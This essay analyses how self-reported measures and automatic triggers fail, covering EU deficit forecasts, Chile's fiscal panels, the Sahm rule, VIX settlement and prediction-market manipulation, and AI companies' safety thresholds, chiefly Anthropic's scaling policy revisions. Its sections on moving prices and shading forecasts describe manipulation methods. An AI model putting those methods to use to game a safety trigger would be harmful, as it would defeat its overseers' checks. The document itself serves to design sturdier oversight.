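The typical error in European budget forecasts three years ahead is nearly as large as the deficit the EU allows. Errors in growth forecasts explain part of this. When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a point. A finance ministry can therefore make a planned deficit look smaller by about 1% of GDP by assuming two points more growth, without changing any tax or spending programme.

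Optimistic forecasts do not by themselves show that officials intended to mislead. Frankel found that forecasts were most optimistic when the economy was unusually strong or weak, as if officials expected booms to last and slumps to end soon, a mistake that honest forecasters also make.

The forecasts near the EU's limit are harder to excuse. Frankel and Schreger found that, in the years before the financial crisis, only one two-year-ahead forecast by a euro government showed a deficit above 3%. Forecasts bunched sharply below the limit, but actual deficits did not, and the forecast is the number a ministry can change most easily. Euro governments forecast breaches less often than European governments outside the euro, but breached the limit more often. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries with deficits above 3% kept forecasting a return below the limit every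 year until the crisis of 2010, and some continued even then.

Frankel and Schreger also compared governments whose deficits were already above 3% of GDP. Among these, euro members' one-year forecasts were more over-optimistic than non-members' by 1.7% of GDP, and their two-year forecasts by more than 2%. The financial crisis hit several euro countries especially hard, which probably widened these gaps. Euro membership without a breach made no significant difference.

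Canada, by contrast, overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, after it had begun to aim for a balanced budget. It had underestimated them in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Frankel suggests that officials wanted to reduce the risk of missing the target. Governments have a reason to forecast cautiously if they will have to answer for the result, but optimistically if a favorable forecast is enough to satisfy the rule.

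### Chile's independent panels

Frankel recommends Chile's solution, which is to have outsiders make the assumptions that a government is most tempted to skew. Since 2000, Chile has set targets for its structural budget balance, which is the balance it would have if the economy and the price of copper, its main export, were at their long-run levels. The government may run a larger deficit when either is below that level and must save when either is above it. Two panels of independent experts estimate the long-run levels, so a finance minister cannot declare that a copper boom is permanent and spend the proceeds.

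The arrangement held when copper prices rose sharply between 2003 and 2008. Chile saved most of the extra revenue even as the government's popularity fell, so it could afford to spend heavily when the recession came in 2009.

Frankel also reports that Chile's one-year budget forecasts were too pessimistic by an average of 1.4% of GDP from 1977 to 2009. Most of those years came before the panels existed, so the average is weak evidence of what the panels achieved. Frankel and Schreger found that among euro countries above the 3% deficit limit, government forecasts were less biased by about 2.7% of GDP where an independent institution published its own budget forecasts. No EU government was legally required to use the independent forecasts. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that a country that cares about honest forecasts may also be more likely to set up such an institution.

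Chile's recent record is much worse. Torres (2026) shows that the government missed its structural target three years running. In 2023 it aimed for a deficit of 2.1% of GDP and ran one of 2.7%. In 2024 it aimed for 1.9% and ran 3.3%. For 2025 it loosened its original target of 1.1% to 1.6%, and the deficit came to 3.7%. Torres points to repeated overestimates of revenue.

The panels could not prevent this, because they estimate the long-run levels of output and the copper price, while the finance ministry forecasts how much tax it will collect. In 2019 Chile added a fiscal council, which checks whether officials have applied the structural formula correctly. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026) explains that the council does not evaluate the methods behind the ministry's revenue forecasts. One of those forecasts assumed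 that a new law against tax evasion would bring in 0.73% of GDP in 2026, an estimate the budget office has since cut to 0.12%.

The council can object when the government misses a target. Its *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural*, on the missed target of 2024, called for better revenue models, which the budget office promised to introduce. But the council's warnings do not bind the government, which can also change the target. Successive decrees changed the goal for 2026 from a deficit of 0.3% of GDP to 0.5% and then 1.1% (CEF Análisis, 2026). A new government has since set it at 2.6%, using a proposed new method of calculation. The projected deficit for 2026 is 3.7% of GDP by the old method and 2.8% by the new one. The new method may well be better, but it makes the latest target hard to compare with the earlier ones.

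### Aid that a neutral statistic releases

Recession aid reverses the incentives, since most of the people involved want the trigger to fire. Its problems come mostly from the formula.

#### The Sahm rule

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the US government send payments to households automatically at the start of a recession. Congress usually takes months to agree on such payments, so the trigger had to be early and simple. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months:

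ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

The rule signals a recession if ū(t) − min[ū(t−1), …, ū(t−12)] ≥ 0.50 percentage points

Here u(t) is the national unemployment rate in month t. The rule had detected every American recession since 1970 within a few months of its start. Congress never adopted the payments, but investors and journalists began to follow the signal.

In July 2024, the unemployment rate reached 4.3%, after 4.0% in May and 4.1% in June. The three-month average was 4.13%, which met the condition because it was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest average of 3.60%. Yet the economy kept growing, and the committee of economists that dates American recessions did not declare one. Sahm said at the time that she did not think the country was in a recession.

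The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is looking for work, and it can rise without anyone losing a job. Suppose 36 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, a rate of 3.6%. Twelve more people arrive or start looking, and six of them find jobs quickly. Now 42 of 1,012 are unemployed, or 4.15%. The rate has risen enough to set off the rule, although six more people are working. Something similar happened in 2024, when immigration had expanded the labour force quickly and layoffs were still low. In most of the recessions Sahm had tested the rule on, unemployment rose because employers cut jobs.

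If Sahm's proposal had been law, this false alarm would have triggered first-year payments of 0.7% of GDP, or about $200 billion in 2024. The signal had ended by October, when the gap was down to 0.43 points, even though the unemployment rate was 4.1%, the same as in June. The gap had shrunk partly because the lowest months of 2023 had dropped out of the 12-month comparison.

#### Extended Benefits

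In most US states, regular unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits, a programme created by a 1970 law, automatically adds more weeks when a state's labour market is weak. Every state must use the first trigger below and may add the others.

| Trigger | Level required | Comparison with earlier years | Additional benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate, 13-week average (required) | At least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 weeks |
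| Insured unemployment rate, 13-week average (optional) | At least 6% | None | Up to 13 weeks |
| Total unemployment rate, 3-month average (optional) | At least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years | Up to 13 weeks |
| Total unemployment rate, 3-month average (optional) | At least 8% | The same 110% test | Up to 20 weeks |

The insured unemployment rate is the share of insured workers who are drawing regular benefits. People who use up those benefits without finding a job are no longer counted. In a long slump, the rate can therefore fall because unemployed people have run out of regular benefits, which is when they need extended ones.

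The comparison with earlier years, known as the look-back, causes a bigger problem. Lawmakers wanted to help states where unemployment had risen, without paying permanently in states where it was always high. But in a long recession, unemployment is eventually high in the comparison years too. Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 5% in 2008 and then stays at 10%. The state qualifies in 2009 and 2010, because the comparison includes 2008 and the rate only has to reach 5.5%. In 2011 both earlier years are at 10%, so the rate would have to reach 11%, and the additional benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen.

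As this moment approached in December 2010, Congress let states compare current unemployment with the three previous years instead of two. The state in the example would have qualified through 2011 and lost its benefits in 2012. Something similar happened in California, where the extension ended in May 2012 with unemployment still close to 11%. The change only delayed the problem by a year, and Congress let the three-year option expire at the end of 2013. The optional 6% trigger avoids the problem because it has no look-back, but few states had an insured unemployment rate that high.

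Self-interest did partly influence which trigger states chose. The optional test based on the total unemployment rate is easier to meet, and states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits. Only a minority of states had adopted that test before 2009. When the federal government temporarily took over the full cost that year, many more adopted it, and most of them wrote their laws so that the test would lapse when the federal money ended. States could avoid the expense by declining the optional trigger, so they had no need to falsify their unemployment figures.

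### What the two kinds of fault imply for AI triggers

Independent measurement would have fixed only some of these faults. An accountant with no stake in the result would not have called a railway subsidy an investment, and a forecaster with no stake would not have predicted deficits that stopped so reliably at 3%. But California's benefits would have ended in May 2012 no matter who did the calculation. Independent testing is therefore the right remedy for an AI company that skews its results in its own favor, but it cannot fix a badly written threshold.

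In the fiscal record, the most useful check on self-interested reporting is a second number that should agree with the first. Von Hagen and Wolff could detect hidden borrowing because debt should grow in line with deficits. Regulators can partly check an AI company's test results in the same way, by comparing them with what outside researchers and customers get a model to do after release. A single discrepancy would prove little, just as Finland's assets did not prove deceit. But if outsiders found more dangerous ability than the company had reported in one model after another, regulators would have good reason to suspect the tests.

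Triggers also need protection against actions timed around the date of the check. Congress could shift a payday because the law required only one check of the deficit. Similarly, a company that tests a model only before release could hold back better tools or additional fine-tuning until afterwards. If outsiders chose the test dates and kept testing after release, the company would gain much less by waiting.

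When a trigger depends on a forecast, outsiders should supply every assumption that could decide the result. Chile had experts set two of its assumptions, but a third was still too optimistic. If an AI company let an outside panel judge how quickly its models are improving but kept its own estimate of how well the planned safeguards will work, the panel would offer little protection. The company should also publish its old forecasts beside the actual outcomes, since repeated errors in one direction are easier to recognise than a single dishonest forecast.

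The EU found it easier to fine Spain for false accounts than to fine any government for its deficit. An AI regulator may likewise find it easier to punish a company for a false or incomplete test report than for crossing a threshold, particularly if people disagree about whether the threshold was right.

Faults in the formula need different precautions. An AI threshold that compares a new model with the tools already available, as Meta's does, is a kind of look-back. Once several dangerous models are on the market, it can stop firing even though the danger has not fallen. A fixed level that applies regardless of the comparison, like the 6% option for Extended Benefits, would prevent this.

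A trigger based on a ratio can give a false alarm, as the Sahm rule did in 2024. If a company's trigger is the share of its research code that AI writes, the share will rise when the company lays off programmers, even if its AI has not improved. Designers can ask what else could change the ratio and require a second sign before the most expensive response begins. They could also make the first response small, since a false alarm is acceptable if it only leads to more testing, but not if it immediately costs $200 billion.

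Testing a formula on past data would have exposed the weakness of China's circuit breaker, and it can reveal many of these faults too, especially if designers add hypothetical cases in which the danger stays high for years. But it would not have revealed Europe's creative accounting, because deficits and stock-flow adjustments were almost unrelated before 1998. The connection appeared only once governments had a reason to create it. A measure of AI capability that has been reliable while little depended on it may therefore become less reliable once it can delay a release.

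## Evidence on manipulating prices and forecasts that decide outcomes

A market price looks harder to distort than a finance ministry's forecast because nobody sets it alone, and anyone who pushes it to the wrong level gives other traders a chance to profit. That protection weakens when a manipulator could gain more from something that depends on the price than they would lose in the market.

### The VIX settlement

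The VIX, an index run by the Chicago exchange Cboe, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days. Cboe calculates it from the prices of S&P 500 options, which pay out if the share index ends above or below a stated level (the strike price). Investors also trade futures and options on the VIX itself, and each month billions of dollars of these contracts settle at a single value.

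Cboe uses the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes for most of the day, but for settlement it uses the prices from one opening auction, at 8:30 am Chicago time (Cboe, 2018). The calculation covers mainly "out-of-the-money" options, which would pay nothing if the S&P 500 stayed where it was. It starts with strikes near the current level of the index and works outwards, stopping after two consecutive options with no bids.

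These rules give some very cheap options a lot of influence. The formula divides each option's price by the square of its strike. If strikes are evenly spaced and the S&P 500 is at 2,690, a one-cent rise in an option with a strike of 1,400 counts about 3.7 times as much as the same rise in one with a strike of 2,690. A bid for one nearly worthless option can also bring options that are further out of the money into the calculation.

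Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at the moment the VIX settled, but only in the out-of-the-money options used to calculate the settlement value. The jump was larger in options with more influence on that value.

This pattern could also arise without manipulation. An investor who wants to keep the same bet on volatility when their VIX futures expire can buy the underlying options in the formula's proportions just as the futures settle. Cboe gave this explanation in Bloomberg's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, and several options traders also rejected claims of overt manipulation. Griffin and Shams tested the explanation, partly by comparing the VIX with a similar European contract that settles differently, and concluded that manipulation fitted the data better.

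In April 2018 the VIX settlement value differed by more than 12% from the opening value calculated seconds later. Cboe acknowledged that one trader had submitted an order for 212,000 options, in proportions that matched the formula, and called the order normal and legitimate. One of the two researchers replied in Bloomberg's *Does the VIX Need Fixing?* (2018) that buying in exactly those proportions is also the cheapest way to move the index. The trader had paid 40 cents, three or four times the price minutes earlier and later, for an option that would pay out only if the S&P 500 fell 48% in a month. The finance professor Craig Pirrong, whose criticism appears in CAIA's *The CBOE and VIX* (2018), added that traders with no interest in moving a price usually try not to.

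An honest hedger and a manipulator would place much the same order. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the trader held VIX contracts that gained from the result, which Cboe did not publish. The researcher estimated that the April gap had distorted the value of VIX contracts by more than $200 million.

A later study used records from 2011 to 2018 that separate types of investor. According to the passage quoted by Harbourfront Technologies (2024), hedge funds and money managers moved prices in the auction in the direction that profited them. *Has the VIX Been Manipulated?* (Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion. It used a model to predict the VIX from recent share returns and volatility, and found nothing unusual in the index's closing values or in settlement prices on 234 expiry days. But the model left about a quarter of the variation in the VIX unexplained,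 so it could easily miss a gap of one or two points on a single morning, and the paper did not examine price movements within the day.

The courts have not resolved the dispute either. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of two suits against banks because one investor had sued too late and the other had not adequately alleged an injury (Bloomberg Law, *Morgan Stanley, Barclays Duck Appeal Over VIX Manipulation Claim*, 2026). Large orders clearly moved some settlements, and some traders probably did this for profit, but nobody has publicly proved intent.

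### Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

Prediction markets allow cleaner tests, because researchers can manipulate the prices themselves. People in these markets trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If that sum is $1, a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%.

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published the best-known laboratory test of price manipulation in 2006. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe its design in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Traders exchanged an asset worth one of three amounts. Half of them learned that one of the wrong amounts was wrong, and half learned the same about the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus based on the median price, which gave them a reason to push prices up. The other traders knew the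 direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulators did not make prices less accurate.

That result is weaker than it looks. The manipulators bore their own trading losses, which limited how far they would go. The market design also came from a 1988 experiment, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger replication of it mostly failed. A market that pools information poorly to begin with has less accuracy for manipulators to destroy.

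Deck and colleagues gave manipulators a much stronger incentive. Traders exchanged an asset worth 0 or 100, and each received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. If five of eight clues pointed to 100, a market that pooled them perfectly would have priced the asset at 80. The manipulators knew the true value, had plenty of cash, and earned money only when forecasters watching the market bet on the wrong answer. They made the trading prices uninformative, although outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. The researchers ran only one session of each version and deliberately favoured the manipulators, so the experiment is better evidence that such manipulation is possible than that it is likely.

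In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) added people who had to act on the prices. Eight traders together had enough information to identify which of three states was true, and four managers then voted on a policy. In some rounds, two of the traders would gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy and lose 400 if they chose the right one. That 1,400-unit difference was more than five times the value of the cash and assets each trader started with, which was 250 units.

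The highest price pointed to the true state in over 90% of markets without manipulators. In markets with manipulators, it did so 75% of the time when everyone knew they were present, and 68% of the time when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present.

When manipulators were present, managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market. Even in rounds with no manipulators, managers who could not rule them out gave up 37% of what they could have gained by following an accurate market. A price-based trigger might therefore fail even when the price is right, because the people who should respond don't trust it.

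In theory, manipulators can also make market prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a manipulator whose target price the other traders do not know. Those traders correct for the average manipulation they expect. Anyone better informed can profit from the errors that remain, which encourages people to investigate. The argument depends on outsiders being able to find out the truth.

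### How long a push lasts in a real market

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies more than a century of American election betting. From 1880 to 1944, New York newspapers reported the odds almost daily before elections, and party officials bet openly. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper accusations that someone had bet to shift the odds. In presidential races, alleged Republican attacks moved the price by about 2 points and alleged Democratic attacks by about 12, and prices returned to their earlier range within days. When state and city races were included, prices were still above that range five days after alleged Democratic attacks. The accusations are imperfect evidence of manipulation, since real news could have caused some of these movements.

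In a clearer case, on 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on the website TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within a few more minutes, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The trader invested about $20,000 and lost over a tenth of it, but the attack received wide press coverage. For comparison, a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

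One of the researchers had also made 11 planned bets on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, choosing at random which candidate to back. The market had about a thousand active traders, and the bets totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading. Half of the average price change from the bets disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a far larger experiment and found effects that lasted much longer. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website whose currency users could at the time convert only into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

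These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. In the more popular half of the markets, a third of the price change they caused disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Where the website Metaculus published its own forecast on the same question, 47% disappeared, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference was only weakly significant.

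A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars also found a gap on every day measured. The push seemed to fade faster, but the sample was too small to be sure. Nobody has run a similar experiment in markets where millions of dollars change hands. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push of a given size could last longer there, because other traders would need more money to reverse it.

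The Iowa and Manifold results are compatible. Iowa had many more traders, who could compare the price with polls and with a second contract on the same election. A 5-point change on a website with little trading is also more believable than a 44-point collapse in three minutes, so fewer people would bet against it. The Iowa experiment was too small to detect a slight lasting effect.

#### Choosing an averaging window

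The TradeSports price recovered almost immediately, but a trigger that read it during the drop would have recorded 10 instead of 54. The VIX settlement is similarly vulnerable because it depends on a single auction. Averaging over a longer period solves this problem only if the distortion lasts for a small part of that period.

The table shows how different averaging windows affect two distortions. The first is the TradeSports attack, treated as a 44-point fall lasting five minutes. The second is a 5-point push that comes at the start of the window and fades at the rate seen on Manifold. The last column shows how long averaging would delay a trigger set at 50% if the true probability jumped from 20% to 90%.

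| Averaging window | Error from the five-minute attack | Error from the slow-fading push | Delay after a real jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 points | 5 points | None |
| 1 hour | 3.7 points | 5 points | 26 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.2 points | Almost 5 points | 10 hours |
| 30 days | Less than 0.01 points | About 3.7 points | 13 days |

A one-day average would stop the first kind of attack with little downside. Even a 30-day average removes only about a quarter of the error from the second kind, and it delays the response by almost two weeks. In a small, inactive market, adding traders or comparing the price with an independent forecast would work much better than lengthening the averaging window.

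### A market that decides an AI company's obligations

No AI company appears to have tied a safety commitment to a market price or a crowd forecast. The main developers' thresholds rely on tests and on each company's own judgement. Where Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a forecast, Anthropic makes that forecast itself. Markets on AI progress do exist, and they made up many of the 817 markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

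Suppose a developer promised to adopt costly safeguards if a market gave at least a 50% chance that its next model would pass a dangerous-capability test this year. The developer knows from internal results that the chance is 80%. It can try to hold the price at 45 cents by selling contracts that pay $1 if the model passes. Each contract is worth 80 cents on average, so the developer loses an average of 35 cents on each one it sells.

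In general, the manipulation is worthwhile if

N × (q − p) < C

where N is the number of contracts the developer must sell to keep the price down, q is the probability it privately believes, p is the price it wants, and C is the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards cost $50 million, the developer comes out ahead unless it has to sell more than about 143 million contracts. Other traders would have to spend about $64 million buying them at 45 cents. A presidential election might attract that much money, but a question about one company's test score probably would not.

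Private information can make the manipulation even cheaper. Traders who know that a seller has seen the internal results may conclude that the model is weak and lower their own estimates, so the developer needs to sell less. If they suspect manipulation, they may buy instead, but they can't easily tell which explanation is right. An insider's trades normally make a price more accurate, but here the developer's stake outside the market gives it a reason to trade against what it knows, as the manipulators did in Deck and colleagues' experiment.

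The developer could also change the outcome, for instance by postponing the test until after the contract expires. A rival that would benefit from the safeguards has the opposite incentive and could push the price up. Their trades might partly cancel out, but nothing ensures that the two would be equally rich or determined. Even without manipulation, the price of a contract on actual harm would reflect both the danger and the response traders expect to it.

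Banning the developer and its staff from trading would help only if someone could identify the traders. The VIX dispute suggests that the market's operator should record each large trader's outside interests and give this record to an independent investigator. Replacing the market with a discussion among people with a stake in the outcome would not obviously work better. Choo and colleagues describe experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which markets outperformed group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead, even though participants trusted the groups more.

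The safest use of such a market is to trigger an inspection. If the average price stays above a set level, outside testers examine the model immediately, and if it stays below, the scheduled tests still go ahead. Pushing the price down would therefore spare a developer only an extra test, which is also the most a rival could cause by pushing it up. That makes C in the formula much smaller, so even a modest market might be deep enough to make manipulation unprofitable.

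## What AI companies did with their thresholds, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have run their own triggers for only about three years, and few of their models have come near a threshold, so their record provides much less evidence than that of stock exchanges or finance ministries. But it is the only direct evidence of how a company treats a trigger that it controls.

Anthropic has the longest record. In 2025 it adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution. In 2026, before a more demanding response was required, it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a new model had reached the highest threshold in its framework.

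### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Existing models needed ASL-2 safeguards, more dangerous models would need ASL-3, and Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. Its central promise, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level.

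Anthropic then revised the policy several times. The table shows the changes that most affected the trigger, with the reasons that the company gave.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written argument that the model is far from the threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | The best tests change too often to fix them in advance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements, not three, and no fixed sixfold buffer | Short deadlines led to rushed tests, and nobody could calculate the buffer reliably |
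| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights | The main danger is many people misusing the model, not a few insiders stealing it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | One company's pause would not make the world safer if rivals carried on |

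Some of these changes followed breaches. In October 2024, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the safety risk minimal. The new version allowed more time between tests and removed the fixed buffer, so neither the delay nor the lack of a sixfold buffer would have broken the new rules. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders could not have discovered, but the episode shows how easily a company can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

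The May 2025 edit is harder to judge. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded anyone with the kind of access a thief would most need, and Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have narrowed the standard because it could not meet the broader one in time, or it may have noticed that the requirement was badly drafted only when its engineers had to apply it.

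A delay on amendments would help separate corrections from changes made to suit an upcoming release. If a looser rule applied only to models tested at least six months after its publication, a company could still fix mistakes but would gain little by editing the rule just before a release.

### A biological threshold that nobody could measure

Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without establishing that any model had crossed its bioweapon threshold. By then its models were passing most of the tests that staff could run quickly. When it announced the rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but that the tests did not show that the risk was high. The policy in force in 2025 required the safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the risk was low, so this uncertainty was enough to trigger them.

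The response included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic found the whole response feasible at a reasonable cost. It also credits the policy with making its staff develop better classifiers, the kind of early preparation advocates of if-then commitments had hoped for. In June 2025 OpenAI announced similar preparations as its models approached a biological threshold.

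A more realistic test might have resolved the uncertainty. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. The company also noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) illustrates both problems. It reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, where help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a quiz, and its result suggests that activating the safeguards of May 2025 may have been a false alarm, at least for the models of that time.

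But a trial of this size could easily miss an important effect. Suppose 5% of novices would complete a difficult set of tasks unaided, and AI would double that to 10%. A trial with 75 people in each group would detect that difference only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 430 people in each group.

The trial's results appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A company that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would have left its models less protected for many months. A company might never remove safeguards if it waited for a trial first, because each new model would need its own.

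This is why the reversed burden of proof worked in 2025 but threatened to become unworkable later. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states at the higher thresholds. It quotes a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". If no test can clear a model and nobody can build the required safeguards, a company that treats the model as having crossed the threshold must pause indefinitely.

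### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published on 24 February 2026, has one list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list keeps the ASL-3 protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The second now includes security that could withstand most state hackers. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

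Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models capable enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over all rivals. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions before it continues.

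That leaves out the case in which a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic gave this case as its main justification for the rewrite, saying it had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic has partly replaced its promise to pause with two publications, one of which is a Risk Report issued every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. The company must describe its tests and safeguards, estimate the overall risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it decides to continue partly because rivals create similar risks anyway, it must compare itself with them and say what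 it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

The other publication is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with public progress reports. One goal is to make Anthropic's own attempts to defeat its safeguards more effective than those of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals.

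Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model capable enough to double the pace of progress and omitted information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic's leaders and the two supervising bodies would decide whether an omission was that important. Reviewers could have no financial interest in Anthropic and would publish their views, including any disagreement. A later version allowed the Trust to request a review.

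The old trigger tied a finding to an action. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a finding that the risk is high and continue if it explains why. Outsiders learn more about the danger this way than they did when the company had to argue that every model was safe enough. But the new policy relies on readers of the report to impose consequences for continuing.

### The case for the rewrite

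Anthropic's three main reasons were that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

A fourth reason is especially relevant to trigger design. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The theory of shading predicts this incentive for any company that measures itself. Anthropic's case is useful evidence because people who worked on the policy recognised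 the incentive, though that does not prove anyone acted on it.

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite and defended it. He argued that public goals work best when they are difficult but achievable. The bioweapon safeguards had been such a goal, and many teams had cooperated to build them. Security against the best-resourced states was not achievable, at least within the couple of years in which Anthropic might need it. Karnofsky thought a promise that Anthropic could keep only by stopping for years would distort the company's priorities and risk assessments.

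He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a core aim. He said the policies were meant to speed up work on safeguards and give regulators something to copy. The escape clause in his Carnegie Endowment primer supports part of this account. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not think anyone could specify them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

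This argument for flexibility over commitment is strongest where the measure is poor, but it is less convincing as a reason to remove every fixed response. Anthropic could have kept smaller responses that it knew it could carry out. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the goals in the Roadmap, or board approval before releasing any model above a set level of capability.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

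Critics mainly complained that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it now described as never having been so firm. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company in the AI safety community, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked someone who found the conditions for a pause unclear, replying that they were "very clear" and quoting the promise. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had been explaining what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.

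Another employee, Drake Thomas, supported the new policy but conceded much of the complaint. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas wrote that the first version and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than the new policy does, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas also said that staff had had wide access to early discussion of something like the new approach since January 2025. Outsiders who relied on the old policy during the following year did not know that the company was considering replacing it.

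The documents had always contained exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a rival that posed a serious risk had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments had been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic had failed to correct the widespread impression that the pause was binding.

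Yet Anthropic did not use the escape clause, so the clause does not settle the matter in the company's favour. Invoking the old clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. Amending the policy required only a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, approval by the board after consulting the Trust, and publication. Anthropic could therefore avoid the clause's requirements by rewriting the commitment. Any escape clause has this weakness unless amending the rule is at least as demanding as using the clause.

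Habryka thought Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz preferred an open retraction in advance to a quiet breach later, but argued that the retraction would make future agreements among AI companies and governments harder. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

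Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought the alternative was a promise it would evade by understating the risk it was adding. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

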